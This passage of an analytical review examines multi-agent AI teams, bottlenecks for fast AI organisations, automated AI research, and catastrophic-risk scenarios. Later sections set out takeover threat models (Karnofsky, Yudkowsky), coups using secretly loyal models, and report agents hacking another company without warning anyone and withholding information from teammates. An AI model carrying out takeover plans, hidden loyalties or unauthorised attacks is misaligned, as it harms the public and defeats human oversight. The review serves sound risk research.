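The surgical team delivered 84% of the required functions on five web applications, compared with 51% for MetaGPT, an existing system in which agents play roles such as engineer and product manager. But it used four times as many tokens, so the improvement may have come from the larger budget rather than the structure. The surgical team scored 85.7% in a second comparison, against 82.0% for a single agent, Anthropic's Claude Code. It used about the same number of tokens as Claude Code but took a third longer. Its lead is too small to mean much, since its own score on one application,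 a system for borrowing equipment, was 78% in the first comparison and 100% in the second.

Wu and colleagues found that a structured team can compete with a good single agent. They did not test surgical teams of different sizes, so their results don't show how much of the loss in large teams the structure would recover.

### How agent teams go wrong

Cemri and colleagues (2025) classified the ways in which agent teams go wrong in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*. They read records of agents at work and identified 14 kinds of failure, in three groups:

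- Some failures come from how people designed or instructed the system. For example, an agent ignores its assigned role, repeats a step it has already finished or doesn't know when to stop.
- Others arise between agents. One agent withholds something a colleague needs, ignores what a colleague told it or fails to ask when an instruction is unclear.
- The rest are failures of checking. The team stops too early, doesn't verify its result or verifies it incorrectly.

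People who used the classification agreed closely on which failure they were seeing, scoring 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Most of the failures would be familiar to anyone who has managed a project. Repeating a finished step is less typical of people, and probably happens because agents lose track of their earlier work.

Withholding information matters most when each member knows something that the others don't. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) tested this in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, using hidden profiles like those Stasser and Titus gave to students. In one task, four agents had to choose where to send people in an emergency. All four knew that a bridge led to West City, a tunnel led to East Town and a mudslide had blocked the walking trails to North Hill, so North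 Hill looked like the worst choice. Each agent also knew a fact that the others didn't: the river was just below the bridge, a dam upstream was about to release water, a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and a fire had blocked the truck. Together, these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, which leaves driving up to North Hill.

The researchers gave 65 such tasks to 15 models. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly 80.7% of the time, while teams whose members each had some of the facts did so 30.1% of the time. Larger teams did worse. The agents could use a fact once another agent had mentioned it, but they tended to settle on an answer before asking what the others knew.

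On three of the tasks, Li and colleagues also tested people:

| | Before discussion, facts divided | After discussion, facts divided | With all the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 agents | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

The agents did better than people when they had all the facts. When the facts were divided among team members, discussion closed 54% of the gap for people but only 31% for agents. So these agents had the same problem as people, but worse, even though they could read each other's messages almost instantly.

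The agents did not know that they had different information, whereas most real teams would know this. GPT-4.1 wrote 57 of the 65 tasks, and the researchers kept only those that it could solve when given all the facts but usually not when given only some. This selection makes the gap larger than it would be in ordinary work. It doesn't explain why discussion helped so little, because the researchers did not use the results after discussion to select tasks.

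Even so, part of the problem seems easy to fix. A simple set of rules for how agents communicate improved results substantially across several model families. People can follow such rules too, but a firm would have to train and remind its staff, whereas it can put the rules into every agent's instructions.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own small test, in which the facts were divided among the agents, was less encouraging. Debate did better than a vote that used less compute, but worse than a placebo debate in which the messages had the wrong content, and worse than guessing among the four options.

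### Large projects outside the laboratory

In *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), Anthropic described a team in which a lead agent planned a search, gave parts of it to other agents and combined their findings. On Anthropic's internal test of research tasks, the team scored 90.2% higher than a single agent using the same model as the lead. For example, the team could find all the board members of the large American information technology companies, because different agents could look up different companies.

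The team used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and a single agent used about four times as many, so the team used nearly four times as many as one agent. Anthropic also found that the number of tokens used explained 80% of the differences in performance on a related test of web research. Much of the gain may therefore have come from using more tokens, and a test that gave both the same number might have shown a smaller one. This may not matter to a company that needs an answer. A team is a practical way to use more tokens on one question, since each agent has its own context window and they can all search at the same time.

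In early versions of the system, the lead agent sometimes started 50 others to answer a simple question, and agents distracted each other with too many updates. Anthropic also said that most programming tasks have fewer independent parts than research tasks do.

An exception is porting, which means producing a new version of an existing program, for example in another programming language. In July 2026, one engineer supervised a port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code. About 50 agent workflows produced 535,496 lines in 11 days. Reading them all at one line per second would have taken more than 13 hours a day, so the engineer must have left most of the checking to automatic tests and other agents.

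Work is much easier to divide and check when the agents are rewriting an existing program. The original programmers have already split it into parts and decided how the parts fit together, so an agent can rewrite one file without negotiating the design with the agent working on the next. If an agent isn't sure what a function should do, it can read or run the original instead of asking another agent. The old program's tests also show whether the new one behaves the same way.

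A port is therefore much less demanding than a new product. Nobody has to decide what the program should do, a kind of decision for which an organisation depends on its best judgement. Tests also miss faults that nobody thought to test for, such as a security weakness that appears only in the new version. Nobody gave the same port to a single agent with the same budget, so we can't tell from the project how much the team contributed. A single agent would at least have taken much longer, because a port of this size has thousands of pieces that many agents can rewrite at once.

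### Do stronger models work together better?

So far, being good at tasks doesn't seem to make a model good at teamwork. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) reports that models which do well alone often do much worse when they have to collaborate. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that two models programming together did worse than one. In Li and colleagues' tests, neither a model's size nor its accuracy when alone reliably predicted how well a team of its copies would pool their facts, though Google's Gemini 2.5 models did better than most.

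*More Capable, Less Cooperative* tested eight models on tasks where agents lost nothing by helping each other, and told them to maximise the group's revenue. Teams using OpenAI's o3 achieved 17% of the best possible result, while teams using the weaker o3-mini achieved 50%. To separate failures of competence from failures of cooperation, the researchers replaced one side of the communication with a program that always did its part. Some models failed because they were not competent enough, and clear rules for communicating roughly doubled their performance. Several capable models instead withheld information, although they gained nothing by it, and a small reward for sharing made them more cooperative.

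This looks like the loss of effort in human groups, but the cause must be different, since an agent doesn't get tired or want to avoid effort. Developers have mostly trained models to complete tasks alone or with one user, which may have left them with poor habits for teamwork. If so, training them in teams could improve their teamwork faster than a firm could change its staff's motives.

Newer models can still gain from working in teams. Kim and colleagues tested three models not used to fit their equation, on the benchmark for finding information on the web. The best team raised the success rate from 45% to 48% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from 36% to 50% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 34% to 48% for Gemini 3 Flash. The comparison somewhat favours teams, because it sets one agent against the best of four teams. But the gains fit the idea that a team helps most where a single agent is weak.

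A stronger model therefore reduces the need for a team on tasks of a given difficulty, even if it is no better at teamwork. Single agents will pass 45% on more of today's benchmarks, so firms will have less reason to use teams for those tasks. But firms will also give agents larger jobs, on which even a strong agent may fail often or take too long. Xin Liu, one of Kim's co-authors, told VentureBeat that companies should invest in both better models and teams, because better models raise baseline performance while teams remain useful for work that divides naturally (*Research shows more agents isn't a reliable path to better enterprise AI*).

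The problems of human teams that recur most clearly in agent teams are problems of communication. Agents lose context when they hand over work, read more messages as the team grows, agree too early and fail to mention what only they know. Each message takes less time because agents read and write faster than people, but they still have to work out what their colleagues need to hear, and GPT-4.1 was worse at this than people were. Better training might change that quickly. The newest models in these controlled comparisons date from late 2025, so the results may understate what the strongest models of late 2026 can do together.

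## What would still slow an AI organisation down?

An AI organisation could run many copies at high speed, but parts of its work would still take as long as they do now, because thinking a thousand times as fast doesn't make concrete set any sooner. Amdahl's law, which gives the benefit of splitting a project among many copies, also applies to speeding up part of a project in any other way.

Suppose a project takes one year. A share s of that time goes on things that nobody can speed up, and the organisation learns to do everything else k times as fast. The first part still takes s years, and the rest now takes (1 − s)/k years. Dividing the old time by the new one gives the speed-up:

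1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

| Share that can't be accelerated (s) | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 | Upper limit (1/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 91 | 500 | 1,000 |

If s is 10%, raising k from a thousand to a million only increases the speed-up from 9.9 to 10. Halving s while k stays at a thousand increases it to 19.6. An organisation that already thinks very fast would therefore gain most by waiting less.

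### Experiments, factories and approvals

In an invented example, an engine takes 1,000 days to develop, 600 of them for design and analysis. If an AI organisation does that work a thousand times as fast, the project still takes about 401 days. The organisation could shorten it further by finding most of the faults in simulation, so that it builds and tests one prototype instead of three.

| Stage | Days now | Days with faster thinking | Days with simulation as well |
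|---|---|---|---|
| Design and analysis | 600 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Building prototypes | 150 | 150 | 50 |
| Testing prototypes | 150 | 150 | 50 |
| Waiting for approval | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Total | 1,000 | 401 | 201 |

Faster thinking makes the project 2.5 times as fast, and simulation makes it five times as fast. The regulator's 100 days are now half of the total.

Simulation helps most where people already understand the underlying science. Engineers can calculate airflow over a wing fairly well, but nobody can calculate how a new drug will affect a patient over 20 years. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out that more intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use, or bring forward an election whose date is set in a constitution. Doctors can sometimes judge a drug by an early sign, such as a shrinking tumour, but these signs can be misleading. A good planner could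 also get more from each experiment, learning in five rounds what used to take 20.

Large training runs would delay an organisation that wanted to improve its own models. Each step of training starts from the weights that the previous step produced, so the steps must run in order. Researchers save time by trying ideas on small models first, but what works on a small model may not work on a large one. Anthropic had a team of Claude agents work on how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. In about a week, two researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. But their solution didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

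Speeding up one stage can also overload the next. In its first weeks in a security project, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious weaknesses in important software. Anthropic says repairing such weaknesses is now the slowest part of cyber defence.

### Computing power as the scarce input

A firm that can copy its best worker would run short of computing power before talent. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Patel suggests such a firm should use the most computing power on its most valuable decisions. He thinks Google might reasonably spend $100 billion a year on computing for an AI chief executive, which could simulate how regulators and rivals would respond to thousands of strategies. Google couldn't use the chips running those simulations to run AI engineers at the same time.

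In AI research, the copies also compete with their own experiments. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on the final training of released models. The other 90% went on experiments. More has since gone on running AI workers. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. (That share must have been 1% or less to begin with, since it can't now exceed 100%.)

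Suppose it takes one unit of computing to think of an idea and nine to test it. A firm with 1,000 units can think of and test 100 ideas. If better software made the thinking free, the firm could test 111. This is Amdahl's law again, applied to computing instead of time. The firm would gain far more from choosing better ideas. If one idea in ten works, 100 tests produce 10 successes. If better judgement raised that to one in five, the same tests would produce 20.

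It isn't clear that AI systems have such judgement yet. Anthropic took 129 moments when its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked them what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than what the researcher did 64% of the time, compared with 51% for a model from five months earlier. But for 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it judged the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time.

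It is also unknown how far clever thinking can replace experiments. Cunningham and colleagues describe an inconclusive attempt to estimate this from changes in the relative prices of labour and computing. If every idea needs a fixed amount of testing, a firm with no spare computing for tests would gain nothing by adding copies of its AI system.

A successful firm can buy more chips with its profits. The world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, which is very fast for heavy industry but slow for an organisation that thinks a thousand times as fast as people. New chips also require factories, electricity and land, and therefore other people's consent. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States.

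### Why planning needs an outside test

In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no central planner could run an economy efficiently, because the necessary knowledge is scattered among people who can't pass it all on. Much of it is tacit, or concerns a particular place and moment, such as which lorry is about to travel half empty. Hayek concluded that the people on the spot should make the decisions.

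Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, ask whether AI undermines this argument. They model a headquarters and two local managers, who might each run a café. A manager's effort is worth λ times as much if headquarters directs both cafés together. Without headquarters, the manager could get only a fraction α of the effort's value. Central ownership is certain to be better if

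λ > 1 + 3α

With α at 0.2, coordination would have to make a manager's effort more than 1.6 times as valuable. This assumes local knowledge can be transferred. If it can't, local ownership is always better in the model, because headquarters can't use a café without its manager's knowledge, and a manager who owns the café has more reason to learn what the neighbourhood likes.

AI could make much more of this knowledge transferable. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give the example of Walmart, which analyses detailed sales data centrally and may now know more about demand for peppermint ice cream than a local shopkeeper would. They predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers. An AI organisation might centralise even further than their model implies, because an AI copy may be willing to study a café's customers without owning the café.

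But some knowledge doesn't exist anywhere until somebody acts. Nobody knows how many people will buy a new product at £30 until a shop offers it at that price. Patel takes a related argument from Gwern Branwen, who says that planning inside a firm needs an outer test of success, which profit and loss provide in a market. Without one, a firm's internal targets can drift away from what customers want. AI copies that judged each other's designs might spend a year perfecting something that only they liked, and might not notice because they share many blind spots.

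A firm learns slowly from profit and loss. If it thinks a thousand times as fast as people but gets useful sales figures only every three months, it does the equivalent of 250 years of planning between one set of figures and the next, most of it based on the same old evidence. The firm could learn much more each quarter by trying a thousand versions of a product in a thousand shops at once, but it would still have to wait for the quarter to end.

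### Would AI firms grow much larger?

The economist Ronald Coase argued that firms exist because using markets takes time and money, for example to find suppliers and agree contracts. A firm does a job itself when organising the work internally costs less. Patel infers that AI firms will be much larger than today's, because copies that exchange internal states could coordinate with very little time or money.

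But AI would also make markets cheaper to use. Suppose making a part costs £10 in internal coordination and buying it costs £12 in searching and negotiating, so the firm makes it. If AI cuts these costs to £2 and £1, the firm should buy the part instead, even though internal coordination now costs a fifth as much. Patel could reply that separate firms wouldn't want to share their models' weights or internal states, so costs would fall further inside firms than between them. That seems plausible, but nobody has measured it.

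The need for an outside test doesn't set a maximum size either. A firm with a million copies can read its sales figures as easily as a firm with a thousand. Patel suggests that a large AI firm could imitate a market internally by giving more money and computing power to departments that perform well. He doesn't think a single firm would inevitably take over the economy, because a firm that grows too large may lose touch with the market. This is plausible partly because profit becomes a worse test when a firm has few rivals. Customers with nowhere else to go will keep paying for a bad product, so the firm may not discover its mistake for years.

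### When people have to check the work

Today's organisations combine people with AI, and the people are often the slowest part. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a medium-sized software company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that AI should double engineers' output within a year. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed changes to its code. The study covers 196,212 of them, by 802 developers, from January 2024 to April 2026.

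The company met its target in the tenth month, when pull requests per active developer had risen from 21 to 44 a month. Part of that increase might have happened anyway, so the researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of colleagues in the same months. They attributed a 46% increase to AI, although developers had chosen when to start using it and how much. The gain was about 44% in newer parts of the code. In parts that dated from before 2022, it was only 12%, too small to distinguish from chance.

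Because the company also had more developers, the total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold. The number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so there were about twice as many per reviewer. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%.

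These percentages understate the change because the number of pull requests had tripled. For every 100 pull requests before, 11 had no human review. There were now 310, and about 99 of them had none, roughly nine times as many.

Review still caused delays. Pull requests labelled as written by AI took about 20% longer to get from their first human review to approval than others of similar size by the same developer. But He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. Developers didn't undo a larger share of changes, and AI-written changes weren't followed by unusually many repairs. These measures would miss slower damage, such as code that becomes harder to understand. The company gave its staff unlimited access to AI tools, so the researchers regard its gains as an upper bound rather than an industry average.

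Human review also became a bottleneck at Anthropic, where the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median answer was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI, and Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Staff also came up with far more ideas and projects than the company could pursue.

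An AI organisation could avoid this delay by letting copies do all the checking. Anthropic already relies heavily on automatic checks. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's main internal platform in August 2026. Software checked every action before an agent carried it out and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 in the month. Each week, a second system flagged about 100,000 records of agents' work for further automatic review, and people saw about 50 of them.

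Removing people from the checks speeds up the work, but it also removes reviewers whose mistakes differ from the models', so the owners might insist on some human review. They can also stop work when something goes wrong. OpenAI paused some training after discovering that its models had hacked the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, as Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

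### Is AI research speeding itself up?

AI companies have more reason to automate AI research than any other work they do, and Anthropic has begun to publish figures on its progress. Its index runs from 0, where AI plays no part, to 5, where AI works without human involvement. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

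Anthropic based the index on about 15,000 tasks sampled from its internal records, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. Claude investigated how staff and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate copy of Claude rated the level of automation. An internal judgement like this needs an outside test, because both copies may overrate work done by Claude.

The index also measures who does the work, not how much faster it gets done. If 26% of the work, measured by time, became a thousand times as fast and the rest stayed the same, the work as a whole would be only 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be larger, since AI also helps with most of the other 74%. It could also be smaller, if the work that Claude leads wasn't delaying the next model.

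Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out when such help would make progress self-sustaining, meaning it would keep accelerating even if the supply of researchers and computing stopped growing. In the loop they describe, more research effort makes training more efficient, so the same computing produces a more capable model, which then adds to research effort.

They estimated the strength of each link:

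1. Research effort and the efficiency of training have both roughly tripled each year, so 1% more effort seems to bring about 1% more efficiency.
2. An increase of 1% in efficiency raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, by about 0.065 points.
3. To keep the loop going, those 0.065 points must add at least 1% to research effort. One full point must therefore add about 1/6.5, or 15%.

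They then roughly estimated how much each point adds to researchers' productivity. Between February 2025 and mid-2026, Anthropic's models gained 16 points. If AI made no difference to productivity at the start and made researchers four times as productive by the end, as Anthropic's staff reported, each point added about 9%, since 1.09¹⁶ is about 4.

At 9% per point, a 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.56% to research effort. The extra effort raises efficiency by another 0.56%, then 0.32%, and so on, for a total gain of about 2.3%. This feedback more than doubles the effect of each improvement, but each round adds less than the one before.

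Both numbers are uncertain. The 9% is probably too high as an average, because staff tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and because their work is only one part of research effort, which also includes computing. But an average over the whole period may hide a recent rise. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point has been growing, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

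Even if the loop passed the threshold, the acceleration might not last. Some improvements have a ceiling. If software uses half of a chip's capacity, better software can at most double the chip's output. Other improvements leave a bottleneck. Suppose training has two stages that each use half of the computing, and AI makes one of them a thousand times as efficient. The total computing needed falls by only about half, and further progress depends on the other stage.

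Better algorithms may also need more computing before they help. To show this, Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme case in which capability C depends on the quality of the algorithms, A, and the computing used in training, T:

C = min(A, T) × T

With T fixed at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles C from 50 to 100. Raising A from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing until the firm gets more computing. Research has found that much past progress in algorithms mainly benefited large training runs, though the gains from better algorithms are unlikely to depend on computing as strictly as in this formula.

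AI might also speed up only the tasks that are easy to check. Anthropic regularly asks its models to make a small training program run faster. The average speed-up rose from about three-fold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach four-fold. Software can measure success on this task, which isn't true of most business decisions. Anthropic warns that the result depends on how inefficient the original program was, and that real training wouldn't speed up as much.

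*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), which models the same kind of feedback, concludes that progress can be rapid without a self-sustaining loop, and that a system can cross the threshold for such a loop before any acceleration is visible. Companies could help outsiders tell whether progress is self-sustaining by publishing how much of their research budgets they spend on running AI workers. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on this for any company.

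## What could an AI organisation do that human ones cannot, and how does that bear on catastrophic risk?

An AI organisation might do things that no company or government can, although it would still have to wait for experiments, factories and sales figures. It could react faster than its rivals, keep a very large plan consistent, expand within days and solve problems that need one larger mind rather than more minds. These abilities would be useful for ordinary business, but they also matter for catastrophic risk, which here means the risk that AI kills a large part of humanity or permanently takes away people's control over their future.

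### Reacting faster than rivals or governments

If a government needs three days to decide how to respond to a move, an opponent that thinks 20 times as fast has the equivalent of 60 days of thinking time to prepare for the response.

Software is already faster than people at narrow tasks. On 6 May 2010, while programs traded with each other in fractions of a second, the price of a widely traded contract on American shares fell by more than 5% in under five minutes. Before any regulator could have called a meeting, the exchange's software stopped trading for five seconds, and the price soon began to recover.

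Computers have shown this ability where the task is simple and the data arrive instantly. The claim that an AI organisation could outmanoeuvre a government in a long dispute, where much depends on events that neither side can hurry, still rests only on argument. The five-second pause suggests that a safeguard can be as fast as the danger if somebody has set it up beforehand.

### Keeping a large plan consistent

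Plans lose detail at each level of a human hierarchy, so an organisation with fewer levels could keep more of it. A context window of a million tokens could hold 1,000 reports of 1,000 tokens each. If that were enough for an AI manager to supervise 1,000 workers, two levels of management could cover a million workers. If each level passed on 90% of the important information, 81% would reach the top. A human hierarchy with eight subordinates per manager would need seven levels for the same workforce, and 48% would reach the top.

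*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) goes further and suggests that a coordinating agent could in principle deal with every other agent directly.

This ability has been partly demonstrated. About 50 agent workflows kept half a million lines of code consistent when they ported Bun, but the old program already defined what the new one had to do. With an original plan, the manager would have to notice that line 40 of one report conflicts with line 12 of another, and models do overlook details in very long texts. The workers would also have to report the right things, and teams of agents did this badly when each member held different facts.

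### Expanding within days

A company that doubles its staff every year needs ten years to grow from 100 people to about 100,000. An AI organisation with enough chips could start that many copies in hours, and none would need training. We know this is possible because AI companies already start and stop copies as demand changes. It's less clear whether an organisation's ways of coordinating would still work after such sudden growth.

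Chips also limit how fast all AI organisations together can grow. If the world's stock of chips grows 3.3-fold a year, it doubles about every seven months. To expand much faster than that, an organisation must acquire chips that others would have used or find ways to run more copies on the chips it has.

### Solving problems that need one larger mind

Suppose a design works only if twelve conditions fit together, and an engineer can keep four of them in mind. Three engineers could take four conditions each, but the twelve conditions form 66 pairs, and each engineer sees only six. Each of the other 48 pairs is split between two engineers, who have to talk to find out whether the conditions conflict. A single mind that could hold all twelve conditions would see every pair.

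A firm can't enlarge an employee's brain, but a developer can train a larger model or let it process more text at once. AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol is a clear demonstration.

AlphaGo could improve by playing against itself because Go has exact rules and a clear winner. Nobody can play out a war or a merger millions of times to see how it turns out. Some people argue that a larger mind would be as far ahead in strategy or politics as AlphaGo was in Go, but nobody has shown this.

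### How Yudkowsky distinguishes an AI from a corporation

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has written about AI risk for more than two decades, drew up a list of such differences. He was answering people who say that corporations are already superintelligences. His example was a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that wants nothing except as many paperclips as possible. He argued that, unlike a corporation:

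- It could improve its own basic algorithms, so effort spent on becoming more intelligent would bring larger returns.
- It could do serial work much faster, and act before people or corporations had time to respond.
- It could use one big brain with fast internal connections where a corporation has to hire more people and get them to talk to each other.
- It could add perfectly cooperative copies of itself whenever it obtained more computing power.
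- It could turn a short lead over rival AI projects into a very large one.
- It could use tactics that no person had ever imagined, and make up for a lack of resources by inventing new technology or manipulating people.
- It would actually want to kill everyone who might oppose it.

A corporation, by contrast, has to deal with officials, customers and rivals who think as fast as its own staff. Its directors may also go to prison for what it does. Yudkowsky concluded that calling superintelligence no more dangerous than a corporation assumes that none of these differences matters.

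Some items on the list are much better supported than others. Software can clearly run faster and make copies of itself. Researchers dispute how much an AI would gain by improving itself and whether its copies would cooperate perfectly. Yudkowsky included the wish to kill everyone in the definition of his example, so a separate argument is needed for why a real system would have that aim.

The point about short leads depends on speed. If the leading project thinks 100 times as fast as people do, a two-month lead is worth more than 16 years of human thinking. It's worth far less if the project spends most of the two months waiting for experimental results.

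### Could AI with ordinary human ability be enough?

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, argued in 2022 that AI systems could defeat humanity without being more intelligent than people. He asked what would happen if systems that could do anything a remote worker can do joined forces against us, leaving aside why they would want to.

His argument rests on numbers. He assumed that training the first such system would take 10³⁰ operations and that running one copy would take 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computing power used for training could therefore run copies for a total of

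10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 317 million years

More than 300 million copies of an AI system could run for a year each, a number equal to about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to pay for more chips.

The result depends heavily on the size of the training run. A model with a trillion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens, takes about 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train. For that model, the same calculation gives about 28,500 years of work. Karnofsky's figure is 11,000 times as high because his training run is 11,000 times as large. The earlier corrections for less efficient use of chips and for the text that agents read would also cut his figure about 40-fold. That leaves about eight million copies, still nearly four times the number of Walmart employees.

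Karnofsky expected people to create most of these copies for profit and to give them access to money, computers and perhaps robots. The copies might behave well for years, just as people who hate their government usually avoid a revolt that is sure to fail. They would need some computers that people couldn't switch off, which human allies might provide. He argued that AI systems could be dangerous even without bodies, since we would worry about a huge, skilled population on another planet that was trying to bring down our civilisation over the internet.

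Hundreds of millions of new workers who all arrived within a year might be hard for anyone to use well. The copies could easily divide the work of earning money and searching computer systems for weaknesses, but not the decision about when to act. If they all share the same blind spots, 300 million of them may judge a plan hardly better than one would, and a failed attempt would alert everyone. Karnofsky did expect some warning signs, but he doubted that people would react in time. His case rests on reasoning alone, because nobody has observed anything on this scale.

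### Why human limits also protect people

Getting many people to work together is hard, which makes great wrongs harder to commit. Somebody who wants to seize a country needs soldiers, officials and technicians, any of whom may refuse, tell a journalist or work slowly. In August 1991, Soviet officials who opposed reform tried to take power. Their attempt collapsed within three days, partly because an elite unit of the security service refused to storm the Russian parliament building.

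Suppose a plot needs n people, and each has an independent 1% chance of exposing it. The chance that it stays secret is 0.99ⁿ, which is 90% for ten people, 37% for a hundred and less than 1% for 500.

Real people are less independent than this, and many obey. In an experiment Stanley Milgram published in 1963, 26 of 40 participants gave what they believed were electric shocks up to the highest setting when an experimenter told them to continue. Human refusal has often failed to prevent atrocities. But a plotter can't be sure in advance who will refuse, so they have to worry about everyone.

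Copies of one model may remove much of this protection. If a model's willingness to help depends almost entirely on its training, 500 copies provide one chance of refusal instead of 500. In the extreme case, the plot has a 99% chance of going ahead however many copies it needs. This similarity could also make refusal more reliable. A general can replace an officer who won't fire on a crowd, but if developers have trained a model to refuse, every replacement copy will refuse as well. The risk therefore depends heavily on who controls the training.

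In a 2025 report, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar described three ways a small group could use AI to seize power. A head of state or company could replace soldiers and staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to them. Someone with access to a model's training could give it a secret loyalty, which it might pass on to later models it helps build. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan strategy or develop weapons, while everyone else has only weaker systems.

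They recommended that developers train models to refuse to help with a coup, let outsiders check models for hidden loyalties, and share access to powerful systems so that no small group controls them. Governments could require military AI to obey the law instead of one person. These steps are meant to prevent a takeover by people, but they would also make a takeover by AI less likely. A leader who replaces his officers with AI systems also loses the people who could tell him if the systems stopped obeying him.

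Developers can't yet count on agents to raise the alarm. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents joined an unauthorised attack on another company. According to the online explainer *The Hugging Face Incident*, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found no evidence that any agent tried to warn a person. (METR is a non-profit that tests AI models.) Models with different training might act differently.

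People can read the messages that agents write to each other. If agents exchanged internal states instead, investigators would have to work out what long lists of numbers meant, and might miss a plan that would have been obvious in English.

### Do copies have the same aims?

Much of the case for powerful AI organisations assumes that copies of a model work together without conflict. Patel claims that an AI firm would have no "principal-agent problem", in which employees pursue their own ends at their employer's expense. Tomašev and colleagues claim only that using copies of one model reduces such conflicts within a group.

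Copies would probably not shirk to go home early. But a model's weights don't contain one fixed aim that all its copies serve. If a buyer and a seller both use the same model, each copy should try to get a better price for its own client. Even copies given the same instruction, such as "get as much as you can", compete when there is a limited amount to share.

A simple game shows how copies can fail to cooperate. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, gave each player ten points in each of 20 rounds. Players chose how many points to put into a common pool, which the researchers multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. In a game for two, a player who puts in C points when the pool holds T receives

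(10 − C) + 1.6T/2

If both players contribute all their points, each receives 16. If neither contributes any, each receives 10. If only one contributes everything, that player receives 8 and the other receives 18. The pair earns the most in total when both contribute, but each player earns more by keeping its own points, whatever the other does.

In the two-player games, each model faced a different model. The researchers told it either that its opponent was another AI agent or, falsely, that it was playing against itself. In the first version, most models instructed to serve the common good contributed less when told they were playing themselves, while those instructed to maximise their own points contributed more. The largest average change was about four points per round. When Long and Teplica reworded the instructions, stopped repeating the opponent's name and no longer asked for reasons,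 the largest average change fell to 1.3 points.

They also had four real copies of a model play together. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, instructed to serve the common good, contributed up to 2.5 points more when told that the others were copies. But when copies of Meta's Llama 4 were instructed to maximise their own points, being told this made them stop contributing earlier. With neutral instructions, Llama's contributions fell towards zero whether or not the copies were told. Full cooperation would have earned each copy 16 points a round instead of 10.

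The game had no real stakes, the copies couldn't talk to each other and the models date from 2025 or earlier. Only seven of the 12 comparisons between real copies produced clear differences. The results still count against the idea that shared weights are enough for perfect cooperation. They also suggest that an organisation could get much more cooperation by choosing its instructions well, which fits the earlier finding that clear rules help teams of agents share what they know.

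A model chooses each token partly at random, so two copies may reach different conclusions even when they start with the same instructions and information. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) found that an observer could use one copy's responses to predict another's, which suggests that copies tend to share beliefs. But predictions were generally better, and sometimes much better, when they were based on the copy's own responses.

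Contact with other agents can also change how a copy behaves. In *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026), researchers gave models ordinary, kind or malicious instructions and assessed the models before and after they played games in which cooperation competes with self-interest. Some behaved worse after the games, and repeating their original instructions made this worse still. The researchers attributed this to traits in a model's character, such as agreeableness, that its instructions don't mention. They proposed steering those traits rather than repeating the instructions.

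This can be good or bad for safety. An AI organisation that tried to seize power might fall apart, or one of its members might report it. But one corrupted copy might also spread its behaviour through a previously harmless organisation.

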